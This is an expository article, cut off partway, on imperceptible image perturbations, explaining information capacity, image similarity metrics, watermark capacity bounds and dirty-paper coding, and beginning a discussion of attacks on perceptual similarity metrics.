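# Imperceptible image perturbations and non-robust features as information channels

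## Images, distances and bits

An imperceptible image perturbation is a change to a digital image that people do not notice. A computer can detect it because it works on the stored numbers. One program can therefore hide information in an image for another to read. Engineers have done this since at least the 1990s to mark ownership or conceal messages. At least one neural network has learned to hide data in images without anyone intending it to, and neural networks that classify images respond to faint patterns that people do not see.

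### An image as a list of numbers

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the common format, each of these colour values is a whole number from 0 to 255 and takes eight bits to store. An image of 256×256 pixels therefore has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 colour values and takes up 1,572,864 bits.

That figure is also the most that anyone could write into the image. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis of hidden messages from this limit. Each message needs its own image, so there can be no more messages than there are images in the format. Nearly all of those images look like static, but a hidden message can use only the ones that look like the original photograph.

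The original image is the cover image, *x*. The perturbation, δ = *x′* − *x*, is the value-by-value difference between the changed image *x′* and the cover image. It is also a list of 196,608 numbers, most of them small or zero.

### Entropy, noise and capacity

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and left its meaning out of account. If the possible messages have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, their entropy is

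$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and it measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is before anything arrives. Take a source that emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 has exactly that average length. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. For *n* outcomes it can never exceed log₂ *n*, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely.

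Shannon's communication system has a source of messages, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination, with noise altering the signal in the channel. For images, the transmitter encodes a message by changing a cover image. Noise is anything that then alters the file, such as rounding, resizing or JPEG compression. The receiver tries to recover the message from the resulting image.

The sender can see the cover image, but the receiver usually cannot. To the receiver, the photograph acts as interference with values from 0 to 255, much larger than the signal of perhaps one or two steps. The sender can still get a message through by changing each colour value by at most one step, so that it is even for a 0 and odd for a 1. The receiver can then read the message without having seen the original. Petrov and colleagues point to older theoretical work showing that if cover and noise both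 follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the receiver's ignorance of the cover does not reduce how much information can be sent.

Noise does cost something. Mutual information is the entropy of the transmitted signal minus the uncertainty that remains once the receiver has seen the result:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 zeros and ones a second, both equally likely, and noise flips one in a hundred. The rate is 919 bits a second, less than the 990 symbols that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second. If noise flips half the symbols, the mutual information is zero even though the other half arrive correctly, because the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

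Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can give. For a channel that flips each binary symbol with probability 0.1, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per symbol. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the same channel to illustrate a naive way to reduce errors, which is to send every bit three times and take a majority vote. This cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3%, but it also cuts the transmission rate to a third, and getting down to one error in 10¹⁵ takes about sixty repetitions. Shannon proved that codes can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, but not above it. His proof shows that such codes exist without constructing a practical one, so a working system may transmit far less than the channel's capacity.

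### Measuring the size of a change

The simplest measures look only at the perturbation. The L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one colour value:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two changes differently. Shifting all 196,608 values by one step gives an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 443. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 in both norms. Many papers rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of "8/255" means eight steps.

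Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. Changing every pixel value by one step gives a PSNR of 48.1 dB, and 40 dB corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 2.55 steps. For images of a fixed size, PSNR is the L2 norm of the change expressed on a different scale. A PSNR of at least 40 dB in a 256×256 colour image is equivalent to an L2 norm of at most about 1,131, by the conversion that Petrov and colleagues give.

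SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares patches of the two images. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, slide a small window, 11 pixels on a side, across both images and compute three things at each position. Luminance is the mean μ of the values in the window and contrast is their standard deviation σ. Structure is the correlation between the two patches once mean and contrast are out of the way. For luminance and contrast the comparison has the form $(2ab + c)/(a^2 + b^2 + c)$, which equals 1 when *a* and *b* agree; the small constant *c* prevents division by nearly zero. Multiplying the three comparisons gives, in the usual version,

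$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the patches, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Only identical images score 1.

The luminance part penalises relative change. Raising a patch's mean from 100 to 110 lowers the score by less than half a percent, while raising it from 10 to 20 lowers it by about a fifth. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways, all with the same mean squared error of 210 and therefore the same PSNR of about 25 dB. The uniformly brightened copy scored 0.99 and the heavily JPEG-compressed one 0.69.

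LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what happens inside a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, feed both images to a network that has already learned some other task, typically classifying photographs, and record its internal activations at several layers. At each position they scale the activations to unit length, multiply every channel by a weight, and take the squared difference between the two images:

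$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \rVert_2^2$$

Here *l* runs over layers and *h*, *w* over positions in a layer of size $H_l \times W_l$. Identical images have distance 0.

The researchers fitted the weights to predict human judgments of similarity. Viewers saw an original patch of 64×64 pixels and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Even before any fitting, the activations of standard classification networks agreed with the viewers 67 to 69% of the time, against about 63% for both L2 and SSIM. The viewers agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, which left little room for improvement. These comparisons concern how similar two images look, not how much information the difference between them holds.

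### Why people miss faint, fine patterns

Whether someone sees a faint pattern depends on its contrast and on how fine it is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit into one degree of the visual field. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the faintest contrast a viewer can detect. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, a study of an inherited eye disease, the 15 observers with normal sight were most sensitive at about 2.2 cycles per degree, where they could detect a contrast of about 0.65%. Sensitivity drops for much finer stripes because the optics of the eye blur them and each nerve cell in the retina pools light over a small area.

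Patterns at the scale of single pixels are well beyond that peak. On an ordinary 96-dpi monitor seen from 60 centimetres, about 40 pixels span a degree, so a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 20 cycles per degree, nine times finer than the best case. By a rough calculation, though, broad stripes alternating between the neighbouring greys 128 and 129 have a contrast of almost 0.9% on a standard screen, so even a one-step change might just be visible if the stripes had the right width.

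In *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex*, five observers saw brightness patterns best at around 2 cycles per degree, but their sensitivity to colour contrast was highest for coarse patterns and fell as the patterns became finer. They were also less sensitive to both kinds of pattern away from the centre of gaze. Busy surroundings can hide a change too, through what Wang and colleagues describe as masking, in which one image component makes a similar one nearby harder to see. For example, a change that would show against a clear sky can vanish in grass.

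In *castleCSF*, a mathematical model of human contrast sensitivity, larger patterns are easier to detect only until they reach a critical area, which is smaller for fine patterns. Spreading a fine pattern over the whole picture therefore makes it only slightly easier to see. A computer has no such limit and can add up weak evidence from all 196,608 values.

"Imperceptible" ought to mean that people looked and did not notice. Wang and colleagues call judgement by viewers the only "correct" way to measure visual quality, but say it is rarely used because it is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test. They showed viewers an original patch and a distorted one for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the two were the same. Viewers answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted pairs. The overall counts imply that they also called at least 12% of the identical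 control pairs different, so viewers' judgements are noisy too.

Researchers often call a change imperceptible on the basis of a metric alone. Petrov and colleagues count a watermark as relatively imperceptible when its PSNR is above 40 dB. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, describe changes of up to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, almost 13 steps, as nearly imperceptible, although they built those changes to score above 0.5 on LPIPS, a level they treat as visible. Without a test on viewers, we can't tell which of these numbers reflects what people see.

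### Attacks, hidden messages and watermarks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer, or one the attacker chose. The receiver here is a network that nobody trained to receive messages. Such networks also respond to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the label in natural images, but a small perturbation can reverse their correlation with it.

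Steganography hides a message so that nobody notices it exists. Watermarking hides a message, often the identity of an owner or a model, that has to survive ordinary handling such as compression and cropping. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the message, the longer codeword that adds redundancy to it, and the signal embedded in the image. Some watermarks have no message, so a detector can establish only whether the mark is present, which is at most one bit.

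### Room, achieved rate and label information

Three quantities in this field are measured in bits, and writers regularly confuse them. A toy image with ten colour values is enough to show the difference. Suppose no value may change by more than one step, and none is 0 or 255.

Each of the ten values can go down, stay the same or go up, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 permitted images. The base-2 logarithm of that number, 15.8 bits, is the *room*. Petrov and colleagues call it capacity, which can be confused with Shannon's capacity. Unlike Shannon's capacity, room depends only on the limit on visible change, not on noise.

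The even-and-odd scheme sends ten bits without error, so its *achieved rate* is ten bits per image, less than the room of 15.8 bits. If noise then shifts each value by one step with probability one half, the receiver can only guess each bit, and the achieved rate falls to zero while the room stays the same. Real systems also fall far short of the room. Watermarks that survive ordinary processing typically carry 100 to 200 bits, according to Petrov and colleagues, who reached 1,024 bits with a larger model called Chunky Seal.

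Comparing such figures requires care with units. Petrov and colleagues use "bit per pixel" to mean one bit per colour value, and a colour pixel has three values. At one bit per colour value, a 256×256 image carries 196,608 bits, three times the 65,536 it would carry at one bit per actual pixel.

A classifier that answers only "cat" or "dog" conveys at most one bit with its answer, whichever of the 59,049 versions of the toy image it receives. *Label information* is the mutual information between a signal and a class label. It is at most log₂ of the number of classes, and often less. For example, a faint pattern that indicates the correct one of two equally common classes 90% of the time, with the same error rate for each class, gives 0.531 bits about the label. The calculation is the same as for the channel that flips one symbol in ten.

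The decision of a 1,000-class classifier can carry at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) per image, even if an attacker has an enormous number of distinct perturbations to choose from. The attacker can reach this limit only if they can steer the decision to any class and they choose all classes equally often. Someone who reads the network's 1,000 numerical scores, or the activations behind them, may recover much more from the same image.

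## How many messages fit inside an invisible change

The toy image with ten colour values had room for 15.8 bits. The possible changes to a real 256×256 colour photograph are harder to count, because a minimum PSNR limits all 196,608 colour values jointly, so one value can change more if others change less. Petrov and colleagues use geometry to calculate that such an image has room for roughly 600,000 bits at a PSNR of 42 dB.

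### Counting the images in a ball

An image with two colour values is a point on a flat grid of 256×256 points, and an image with three is a point in a cube. An image with *n* = 196,608 values is a point in a cube with 196,608 dimensions. Nobody can picture that, but the L2 norm still measures distance, and a minimum PSNR of τ decibels keeps the changed image within a fixed distance ε of the cover image:

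$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon(\tau) = 255\sqrt{n}\;10^{-\tau/20}$$

The permitted images are the grid points inside a ball of radius ε around the cover image. Each message needs its own image, so the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of these points.

No general formula exists for that number. Even in two dimensions, counting the grid points in a circle is an old problem that goes back to Gauss. Petrov and colleagues use the volume of the ball instead. Each grid point sits in the middle of a small cube with sides of length 1, so counting points is almost the same as measuring volume, and the only discrepancy comes from the small cubes that the surface of the ball cuts through. The volume of an *n*-dimensional ball is

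$$V = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(n/2+1)}\,\varepsilon^n$$

where Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to fractions. For large *n*, Stirling's approximation replaces $\Gamma(n/2+1)$ with $\sqrt{\pi n}\,(n/2e)^{n/2}$. Since ε²/*n* is the mean squared error at the limit, the logarithm comes to

$$\log_2 V \approx \frac{n}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\cdot\text{MSE}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\pi n)$$

For a 256×256 image the last term is less than ten bits, which is negligible. The room is then

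$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\cdot\text{MSE})\ \text{bits per value}$$

Halving the typical change divides the mean squared error by four, which raises the PSNR by 6.02 dB. It also removes exactly one bit of capacity per colour value, or 196,608 bits for the whole image. Capacity is proportional to the number of colour values, so an image twice as wide and twice as high can hold four times as many bits at the same PSNR.

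At 42 dB, the mean squared error is 255² × 10⁻⁴·² = 4.10, so the root-mean-square change is 2.03 steps. Since 2πe is about 17.08, each value has room for ½ log₂(17.08 × 4.10) = 3.065 bits. The 196,608 values together have room for about 602,700 bits, which is more than a third of the size of the uncompressed file and enough for about 75,000 characters of plain text.

The room per value has the same formula as the entropy of a bell curve whose variance is the mean squared error. This is because any one coordinate of a point picked at random from the ball follows that bell curve almost exactly. At 42 dB, more than a fifth of the values in an image picked this way move by three steps or more.

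The ball also contains images that anyone could tell apart from the cover. For example, adding a white square of 4×4 pixels to a plain grey cover still leaves the PSNR just above 42 dB. But the typical image in the ball looks like the cover with faint noise on it, and the visibly different images are such a tiny share of the total that excluding them would hardly change the count.

### Very small balls and the edges of the pixel range

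The volume of a small ball is a poor approximation of the number of images inside it. A limit of about 101 dB, for example, allows only one colour value in the image to change by one step. That gives 393,217 possible images, including the unchanged cover, or 18.6 bits. But the volume of a ball of radius 1, with one dimension for each colour value, has almost 400,000 zeros after the decimal point. For small balls, Petrov and colleagues therefore count the images exactly, using a 1966 method that exploits the ball's symmetry. Once the typical change is about one step, the volume and the exact count agree closely.

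Colour values also stop at 0 and 255. For a medium grey cover, the ball lies entirely inside the cube of possible images only above about 59 dB. At 42 dB the ball extends beyond the cube, because its radius is 898 and the sides of the cube are only about 127 steps away. Petrov and colleagues still use the ball's full volume as an upper limit on the volume of the overlap. They checked this on 16×16 pixel images, where they could compute the overlap by numerical integration, and the two results were close. This is expected, because a point outside the cube must differ from the cover by more than 127 steps in at least one value. That is over sixty times the typical change, and almost no points in the ball have such a value.

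### A code that uses three quarters of the room

Knowing that enough distinct images exist does not give anyone a practical way to turn a message into one of them and back. Petrov and colleagues built such a code by hand for a plain grey image. Inside the ball they place the largest cube that fits, which extends in each direction by the root-mean-square change. At 42 dB that is 2.03 steps, so every colour value can take five levels independently of all the others: the original grey, one or two steps darker, and one or two steps lighter. The encoder writes the message as a number in base 5 and uses one digit per colour value. The decoder subtracts the grey, reads off the digits and converts them back to binary. The message can be as long as

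$$196{,}608 \times \log_2 5 \approx 456{,}509\ \text{bits}$$

The decoder recovers every bit. This is an easy case, because the decoder is given the exact shade of grey and the image arrives unaltered.

The remaining quarter of the room comes from images inside the ball but outside the cube, in which some values move by three steps or more while others barely move. The handcrafted code never uses these images. If all five digits are equally common, its mean squared error is 2, less than half of what the limit allows. Its message length also falls in jumps as the limit tightens, because the number of levels must be a whole number. By 42.2 dB the limit no longer allows two full steps in each direction, so the code drops to three levels and 311,616 bits, where it stays until about 48 dB.

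| Minimum PSNR | Root-mean-square change | Room (volume formula) | Handcrafted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 dB | 4.04 steps | 799,000 bits | 623,232 bits |
| 38 dB | 3.21 steps | 733,000 bits | 551,948 bits |
| 42 dB | 2.03 steps | 603,000 bits | 456,509 bits |
| 48 dB | 1.02 steps | 407,000 bits | 311,616 bits |

### From plain grey to photographs

Medium grey is the best case, because every value can move both up and down. In a pure black image, every value can only move up. Only one of the 2ⁿ combinations of upward and downward directions remains, which leaves 1/2ⁿ of the ball. Capacity in bits is logarithmic, so this subtracts only *n* bits, or one bit per value, leaving about 406,000 bits at 42 dB. No cover has a lower capacity, since every value can move in at least one direction.

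The real loss is slightly smaller than the volume calculation suggests, because that calculation gives only half weight to the option of leaving a value in a black image unchanged. In the toy image with ten values and a limit of one step, a black cover leaves 2¹⁰ versions, or 10 bits, which is a loss of 0.58 bits per value.

With a photograph, the decoder usually does not have the original to subtract, but a small change to the base-5 code makes the original unnecessary. Any five consecutive whole numbers include each remainder after division by 5 exactly once, so the encoder can reach the remainder it needs by changing a value by at most 2. The decoder then divides each value by 5 and reads the remainder. This is the even-and-odd scheme with five classes instead of two, and it again carries 456,509 bits unless some values lie right at the ends of the range.

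Petrov and colleagues account for the unknown cover differently. If two photographs are nearly identical, a marked version of one may coincide with a marked version of the other. They therefore divide the images in the ball among all the covers that might lie in it, which reduces the capacity by log₂ *N* bits for *N* covers. They estimate *N* using neural networks that compress images. One such network stores a 256×256 image as a 32×32 grid of codes, each from a list of 1,024 entries, so it can represent at most 1,024¹⁰²⁴ = 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ different images. Even if all of them fell into the same ball, the loss would be 10,240 bits, or about 0.05 bits per value.

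This estimate is less reliable than the rest of their analysis. The compression network counts pictures that look different, but the covers inside one ball look almost the same. Two shots of a scene taken a second apart can differ in most of their colour values through sensor noise alone, and the network might still assign both the same codes. The real *N* could therefore be far larger. However, the ball doesn't need to be divided up, because two covers can share a marked image as long as it stands for the same message in both cases, which the remainder scheme guarantees. The conclusion that an unknown cover reduces capacity only slightly is therefore safer than the argument for it.

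### Writing on dirty paper

The remainder scheme fails as soon as noise shifts the values by a step or two. Information theorists worked out decades ago what a receiver loses, in the presence of noise, by not knowing the cover. Gel'fand and Pinsker in 1980 considered a channel whose behaviour depends on a state *S* that the sender knows in advance and the receiver does not. For a hidden message, the state is the cover image. If *Y* is what arrives, the capacity is

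$$C = \max\,\bigl[I(V;Y) - I(V;S)\bigr]$$

where *V* is an auxiliary variable that the sender is free to design, and the maximum is over all designs that respect the limit on visible change.

The formula comes from a coding scheme called random binning. Sender and receiver share a long list of codewords sorted into bins, one for each message. To send a message, the sender searches its bin for a codeword that a small change to the cover image can convey. The receiver finds the codeword that best matches the image it receives, and that codeword's bin identifies the message. With *n* colour values, the list can hold about $2^{nI(V;Y)}$ codewords before the receiver starts to confuse them. Each bin needs about $2^{nI(V;S)}$ codewords for the sender to find a suitable one. Dividing the length of the list by the size of a bin gives the number of messages. In the remainder scheme, the bin for the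 digit 3 holds the values 3, 8, 13 and so on.

In 1983 Costa applied this to the case where the cover and the noise both follow bell curves. The receiver gets *Y* = *S* + δ + *Z*, where δ is the hidden signal with mean squared size *D*, and *Z* is noise with variance σ². If the receiver had a copy of the cover, it could subtract it. Costa proved that a receiver without a copy can do equally well:

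$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{D}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits per value}$$

This equals Shannon's capacity for the same noise with no cover image. If the noise is as strong as the hidden signal, the capacity is half a bit per value, or 98,304 bits in a 256×256 color image. Costa compared the problem to writing on dirty paper. A writer who can see the dirt can place the ink so that the message is as readable as on a clean sheet, even to a reader who cannot tell dirt from ink.

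Cancelling the cover outright would not work, because the sender would have to change the picture beyond recognition. The trick is to take only part of it into account, by choosing *V* = δ + α*S* with α = *D*/(*D* + σ²) and keeping δ independent of *S*. Cohen and Lapidoth, in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, give a short proof that this works. The difference *I*(*V*;*Y*) − *I*(*V*;*S*) is the uncertainty about *V* for someone who knows *S*, minus the uncertainty about *V* for someone who knows *Y*. Someone who knows *S* is uncertain only about δ. Someone who knows *Y* can subtract α*Y* from *V*, and the cover drops out:

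$$V - \alpha Y = \delta - \alpha(\delta + Z)$$

With this α, the right-hand side is uncorrelated with δ + *Z*, and since these are bell-curve quantities, the two are independent. The remaining uncertainty is what a receiver would have about δ after seeing δ + *Z* alone. The difference therefore equals *I*(δ; δ + *Z*), the information that would get through if there were no cover.

These steps do not depend on the shape of the cover's distribution, so Cohen and Lapidoth extend Costa's result to covers with almost any distribution, provided that the noise is Gaussian. *Learning to Write on Dirty Paper* (2025) gives the theorem in similarly general terms. The theorem can therefore apply to a photograph whose values do not follow a bell curve.

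It matters much more that the noise is Gaussian. Cohen and Lapidoth also study an attacker who sees the marked image before choosing the damage, and who can therefore do more harm than independent noise of the same strength. With a Gaussian cover, a receiver still does as well without the original as with it, but other covers can carry much less. One example is a cover with only two possible values, far apart, like a scan of black text on white paper. If sender and attacker may make equally small changes, the Gaussian formula gives about half a bit per value. But the attacker can round every value to the nearer of the two levels, which erases all small changes. Only a complete flip from one level to the other survives, and the limit on the sender's changes allows few of those. If the permitted squared change is 1% of the cover's variance, at most 0.08 bits per value get through.

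Capacity also depends on how the limits on sender and attacker are worded. Cohen and Lapidoth found that it is zero if the limits only have to hold on average, because the attacker can then destroy some images completely and leave the rest alone, so the receiver keeps failing on a fixed share of images.

The Gel'fand–Pinsker formula also applies to AI image generators. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (Jeon, Lee and Lim, 2026) analyses watermarks placed in the random input from which a generator makes a picture, so the finished picture need not be altered. The state here is the context, roughly what the picture should show, and the detector has only the picture and a secret key. The paper also requires that, averaged over the key, pictures carrying any given message have the same distribution as the generator's ordinary output.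 In its Gaussian model, hiding the context from the detector again does not reduce the number of messages the watermark can carry.

Petrov and colleagues value these results as theory but think the models fit real images badly. The Gel'fand–Pinsker formula requires the probability distribution of natural images, which nobody knows and which changes with colour format and compression. The Gaussian formulas assume continuous values, but images have whole-number values. The classical models also treat damage as noise added to each value, while cropping, rotating and resizing move pixels around.

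The objection about the unknown distribution matters little when the noise is Gaussian, because Costa's capacity is then the same for every cover. The objection about moving pixels is stronger. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes its values greatly, so the shift counts as severe damage under an additive-noise model, even though nearly all the hidden information is still there.

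### Cropping, rotation and compression

Petrov and colleagues go back to counting images for operations such as crops, flips and rotations. Each new colour value is a weighted sum of old ones, rounded to a whole number, so a matrix *M* can describe the operation up to the rounding. If two marked images become identical after the operation, they can no longer carry different messages, so the remaining capacity depends on how many images stay distinct.

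Their heuristic estimate uses the singular values of *M*, the factors by which it stretches or squeezes the space of images along perpendicular directions. For example, an operation on just two colour values that doubles one and halves the other leaves areas unchanged but loses half of the images. Rounding merges neighbouring points along the squeezed direction, and stretching the other direction creates no new images to replace them. The heuristic therefore multiplies the count by every singular value below 1, ignores those above 1, and drops any direction that *M* flattens completely.

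The heuristic can err either way. If the grid is at 45° to the directions of stretching and squeezing, 60% of the images remain distinct rather than the predicted 50%. The heuristic predicts no loss from a plain 45° rotation, but in two dimensions rounding leaves only about 84% of the images distinct. Petrov and colleagues nevertheless think the heuristic is roughly accurate. At 40 dB, it predicts that about 0.5 bits per value remain after a crop to 0.25 of the image, which is 98,304 bits at 256×256 pixels. Rotations reduce capacity by roughly 2 bits per value.

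They prove their conservative estimate using an upper limit *K* on the number of images that can turn into the same image. At least one in *K* images therefore stays distinct, so the loss is at most log₂ *K* bits. They calculate *K* by enclosing a complicated many-sided region in a box that may be far larger than the region, so the true capacity is probably much higher than the estimate. The results below are for a grey cover at 42 dB, with their "bits per pixel" relabelled as bits per value. A higher percentage means a more severe crop.

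| Operation | Conservative bound, bits per value | Bits in a 256×256 image |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 3.064 | 602,353 |
| Crop and rescale, 25% | 0.107 | 20,958 |
| Crop and rescale, 50% | 0.015 | 3,013 |
| Crop and rescale, 75% | 0.005 | 904 |
| Rotation by 15° | 0.084 | 16,502 |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.075 | 14,676 |
| Rotation by 45° | 0.083 | 16,401 |
| Linearised JPEG, quality 8 | 0.134 | 26,273 |
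| Linearised JPEG, quality 10 | 0.136 | 26,757 |
| Linearised JPEG, quality 15 | 0.137 | 27,020 |

A flip only rearranges the pixels, so it preserves nearly all the capacity. For every other operation, the capacity guaranteed to remain is less than 5% of the original. Petrov and colleagues extrapolated the figures for 256×256 images from 16×16 ones, because the calculation is only feasible for small images. The 904 bits for the most severe crop, for example, are scaled up from about 3.5 bits.

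The results for linearised JPEG need more caution, because it replaces JPEG's rounding with a simpler rule. Ordinary JPEG separates brightness from colour, halves the resolution of the two colour channels in both directions, and converts each block of 8×8 values into 64 coefficients, one for each pattern from coarse to fine. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which is generally larger for finer patterns, and many coefficients become zero. Rounding is the only step that a matrix cannot describe, so Petrov and colleagues instead delete the finest patterns and keep the others exactly. Their quality setting runs from 0 to 15, and at 15 nothing is deleted. Even then, half of the capacity is lost by the heuristic estimate, because the reduced colour channels leave only six independent numbers out of every twelve. At quality 8 and 40 dB, the heuristic still gives more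 than one bit per value.

Real JPEG also rounds the coefficients it keeps. In Petrov and colleagues' example, the smallest step size is 10. At 42 dB, a hidden signal spread evenly over a block typically changes each coefficient by about two. In a plain grey image all the coefficients start at zero, so JPEG would round nearly all of these changes back to zero and erase the signal. The sender could instead concentrate the permitted change in a few coefficients per block, but that leaves far fewer distinct signals to choose from. The proof behind the 26,273 bits therefore does not extend to an ordinary JPEG file with those step sizes.

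The bounds also cover only one known operation at a time. In practice, a watermark often has to survive several operations in a row, and the decoder does not know which ones were applied. Even so, all the conservative figures are well above the 100 to 200 bits that trained watermarking networks typically carry, and Petrov and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the networks.

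## Why similarity scores do not measure information

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS each compute a single score from two images. Shannon information depends on which other signals the sender could have chosen, how likely each one was, and which of them the receiver can tell apart. Neither image contains these facts, so two changes can get the same score even though one carries no information and the other carries hundreds of thousands of bits.

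### Two changes with the same PSNR

Take a 256×256 colour photograph in which every colour value lies between 2 and 253. Make one copy by adding 2 to every value. Make another by tossing a coin for each value, adding 2 for heads and subtracting 2 for tails. In both copies every value has moved by exactly two steps, so the mean squared error is 4 and the PSNR is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{4} = 42.1\ \text{dB}$$

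If the receiver knows in advance that the sender will brighten the picture by two steps, the brightened copy carries 0 bits. The coin tosses have 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ equally likely outcomes, and a receiver who has the original can subtract it and recover all 196,608 bits.

The receiver doesn't need the original if the sender picks the signs by a variant of the even-and-odd scheme. The numbers *x* + 2 and *x* − 2 are four apart, so if you divide each by 4 and drop the remainder, one result is even and the other is odd. The sender chooses the number that gives an even result to send a 0, and the other to send a 1. When the message is random, the signs look like coin tosses.

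No similarity score can solve this problem, even one that, unlike PSNR, distinguishes the smooth brightened copy from the noisy one. Suppose sender and receiver agree beforehand on one particular coin-toss pattern, which the sender then adds to every picture. That pattern carries 0 bits, but it would carry 196,608 bits if it came up in fresh coin tosses. Both cases have the same original image and the same altered image, so any function of the two images must return the same number.

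When there is no noise and the receiver has the cover, the information is the entropy of the perturbation, *H*(δ). Calculating it requires the probability of every perturbation the sender might have used, whereas a similarity score is calculated from only the one they did use. The information received also depends on what the receiver measures. Someone who measures only a picture's average brightness would find the brightened copy two steps lighter, but would typically find the coin-toss copy changed by less than a hundredth of a step.

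A large, obvious change to an image can carry very little information. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees is easy to see and alters most of its colour values, but if the sender can pick any whole number of degrees, there are only 360 possibilities, or 8.5 bits. Sliding the picture by up to eight pixels horizontally and vertically gives 289 possibilities, or 8.2 bits. In an extreme case, the picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, and the sender conveys one bit by either shifting it by one pixel or leaving it alone. The shift changes every value by 255, which gives a PSNR of 0 dB, the lowest possible.

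### What a score can limit

A similarity score does limit how much information a perturbation can carry, as Petrov and colleagues calculate for PSNR, but the limit remains very large even at scores far above the usual 40 dB. Each additional 6 dB lowers the limit by one bit per pixel value only while the typical change is larger than about one intensity step. For smaller changes, the limit falls more slowly.

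At 60 dB, the squared changes in a 256×256 image can total at most 12,784, so the sender can change 12,784 values by one step each. The choice of which values to change, and in which direction, can encode about 81,000 bits. At 80 dB the sender can change only 127 of the 196,608 values, but that choice can still encode about 1,650 bits, or 13 bits per change, 12 of which come from its position.

A similarity score does not guarantee that an image carries any hidden information, because the sender may have had only one signal to choose from. The score is also a poor guide to how much information real systems carry, since Chunky Seal carries messages four times as long as its predecessor's at similar image quality.

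### What SSIM and LPIPS leave out

SSIM gives the same score to any two perturbations that produce the same means, standard deviations and covariance in every window, however different they are otherwise. The constants in the formula also soften the effect of faint noise. With the usual constant for the contrast and structure part, about 58.5, the coin-toss pattern on a flat grey image scores roughly

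$$\frac{58.5}{58.5 + 4} = 0.94$$

A coin-toss pattern added to a textured patch whose values have a standard deviation of 30 scores 0.998. A rule that required an SSIM of at least 0.93 would therefore admit practically all of the 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ coin-toss patterns, even on flat grey, where noise lowers the score most. The uniformly brightened copy of the grey image scores 0.9999. SSIM separates this copy slightly from the noisy one because noise disturbs the structure of a patch. It gives the same 0.94 to a coin-toss pattern that the receiver already knows, which conveys no information.

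LPIPS scales activations to unit length, which hides any perturbation that strengthens them all by the same factor. It also averages the differences over positions, so the score doesn't show where they were.

Fitting the metric to human judgement limits it more fundamentally, because sensitivity to patterns that viewers cannot see does not help it predict their judgements. A metric that matched human vision perfectly would return zero for every imperceptible change, whether the change carried no bits or 600,000. It would therefore be useless for finding hidden messages, even though it would be an excellent measure of visual similarity.

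### Fooling the metrics

LPIPS falls far short of that ideal. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) showed this by attacking it and several other metrics. From the dataset of human judgements behind LPIPS, the study kept the 12,227 samples where all the viewers had picked the same distorted version as closer to the original. LPIPS, built on the classification network AlexNet, agreed with the viewers on 92.4% of these samples, compared with 79.7% for plain L2 distance.

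They then slightly altered the version that a metric had rated closer until the metric rated the other one closer. Their main method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would worsen the rating, moves every value slightly in that direction, and repeats this up to 30 times. No value could change by more than about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. In a separate attack, they changed a single pixel. The percentages below cover only the samples on which the metric's original rating matched the viewers' judgement. DISTS is another metric built on a neural network, and VGG is an alternative network for LPIPS.

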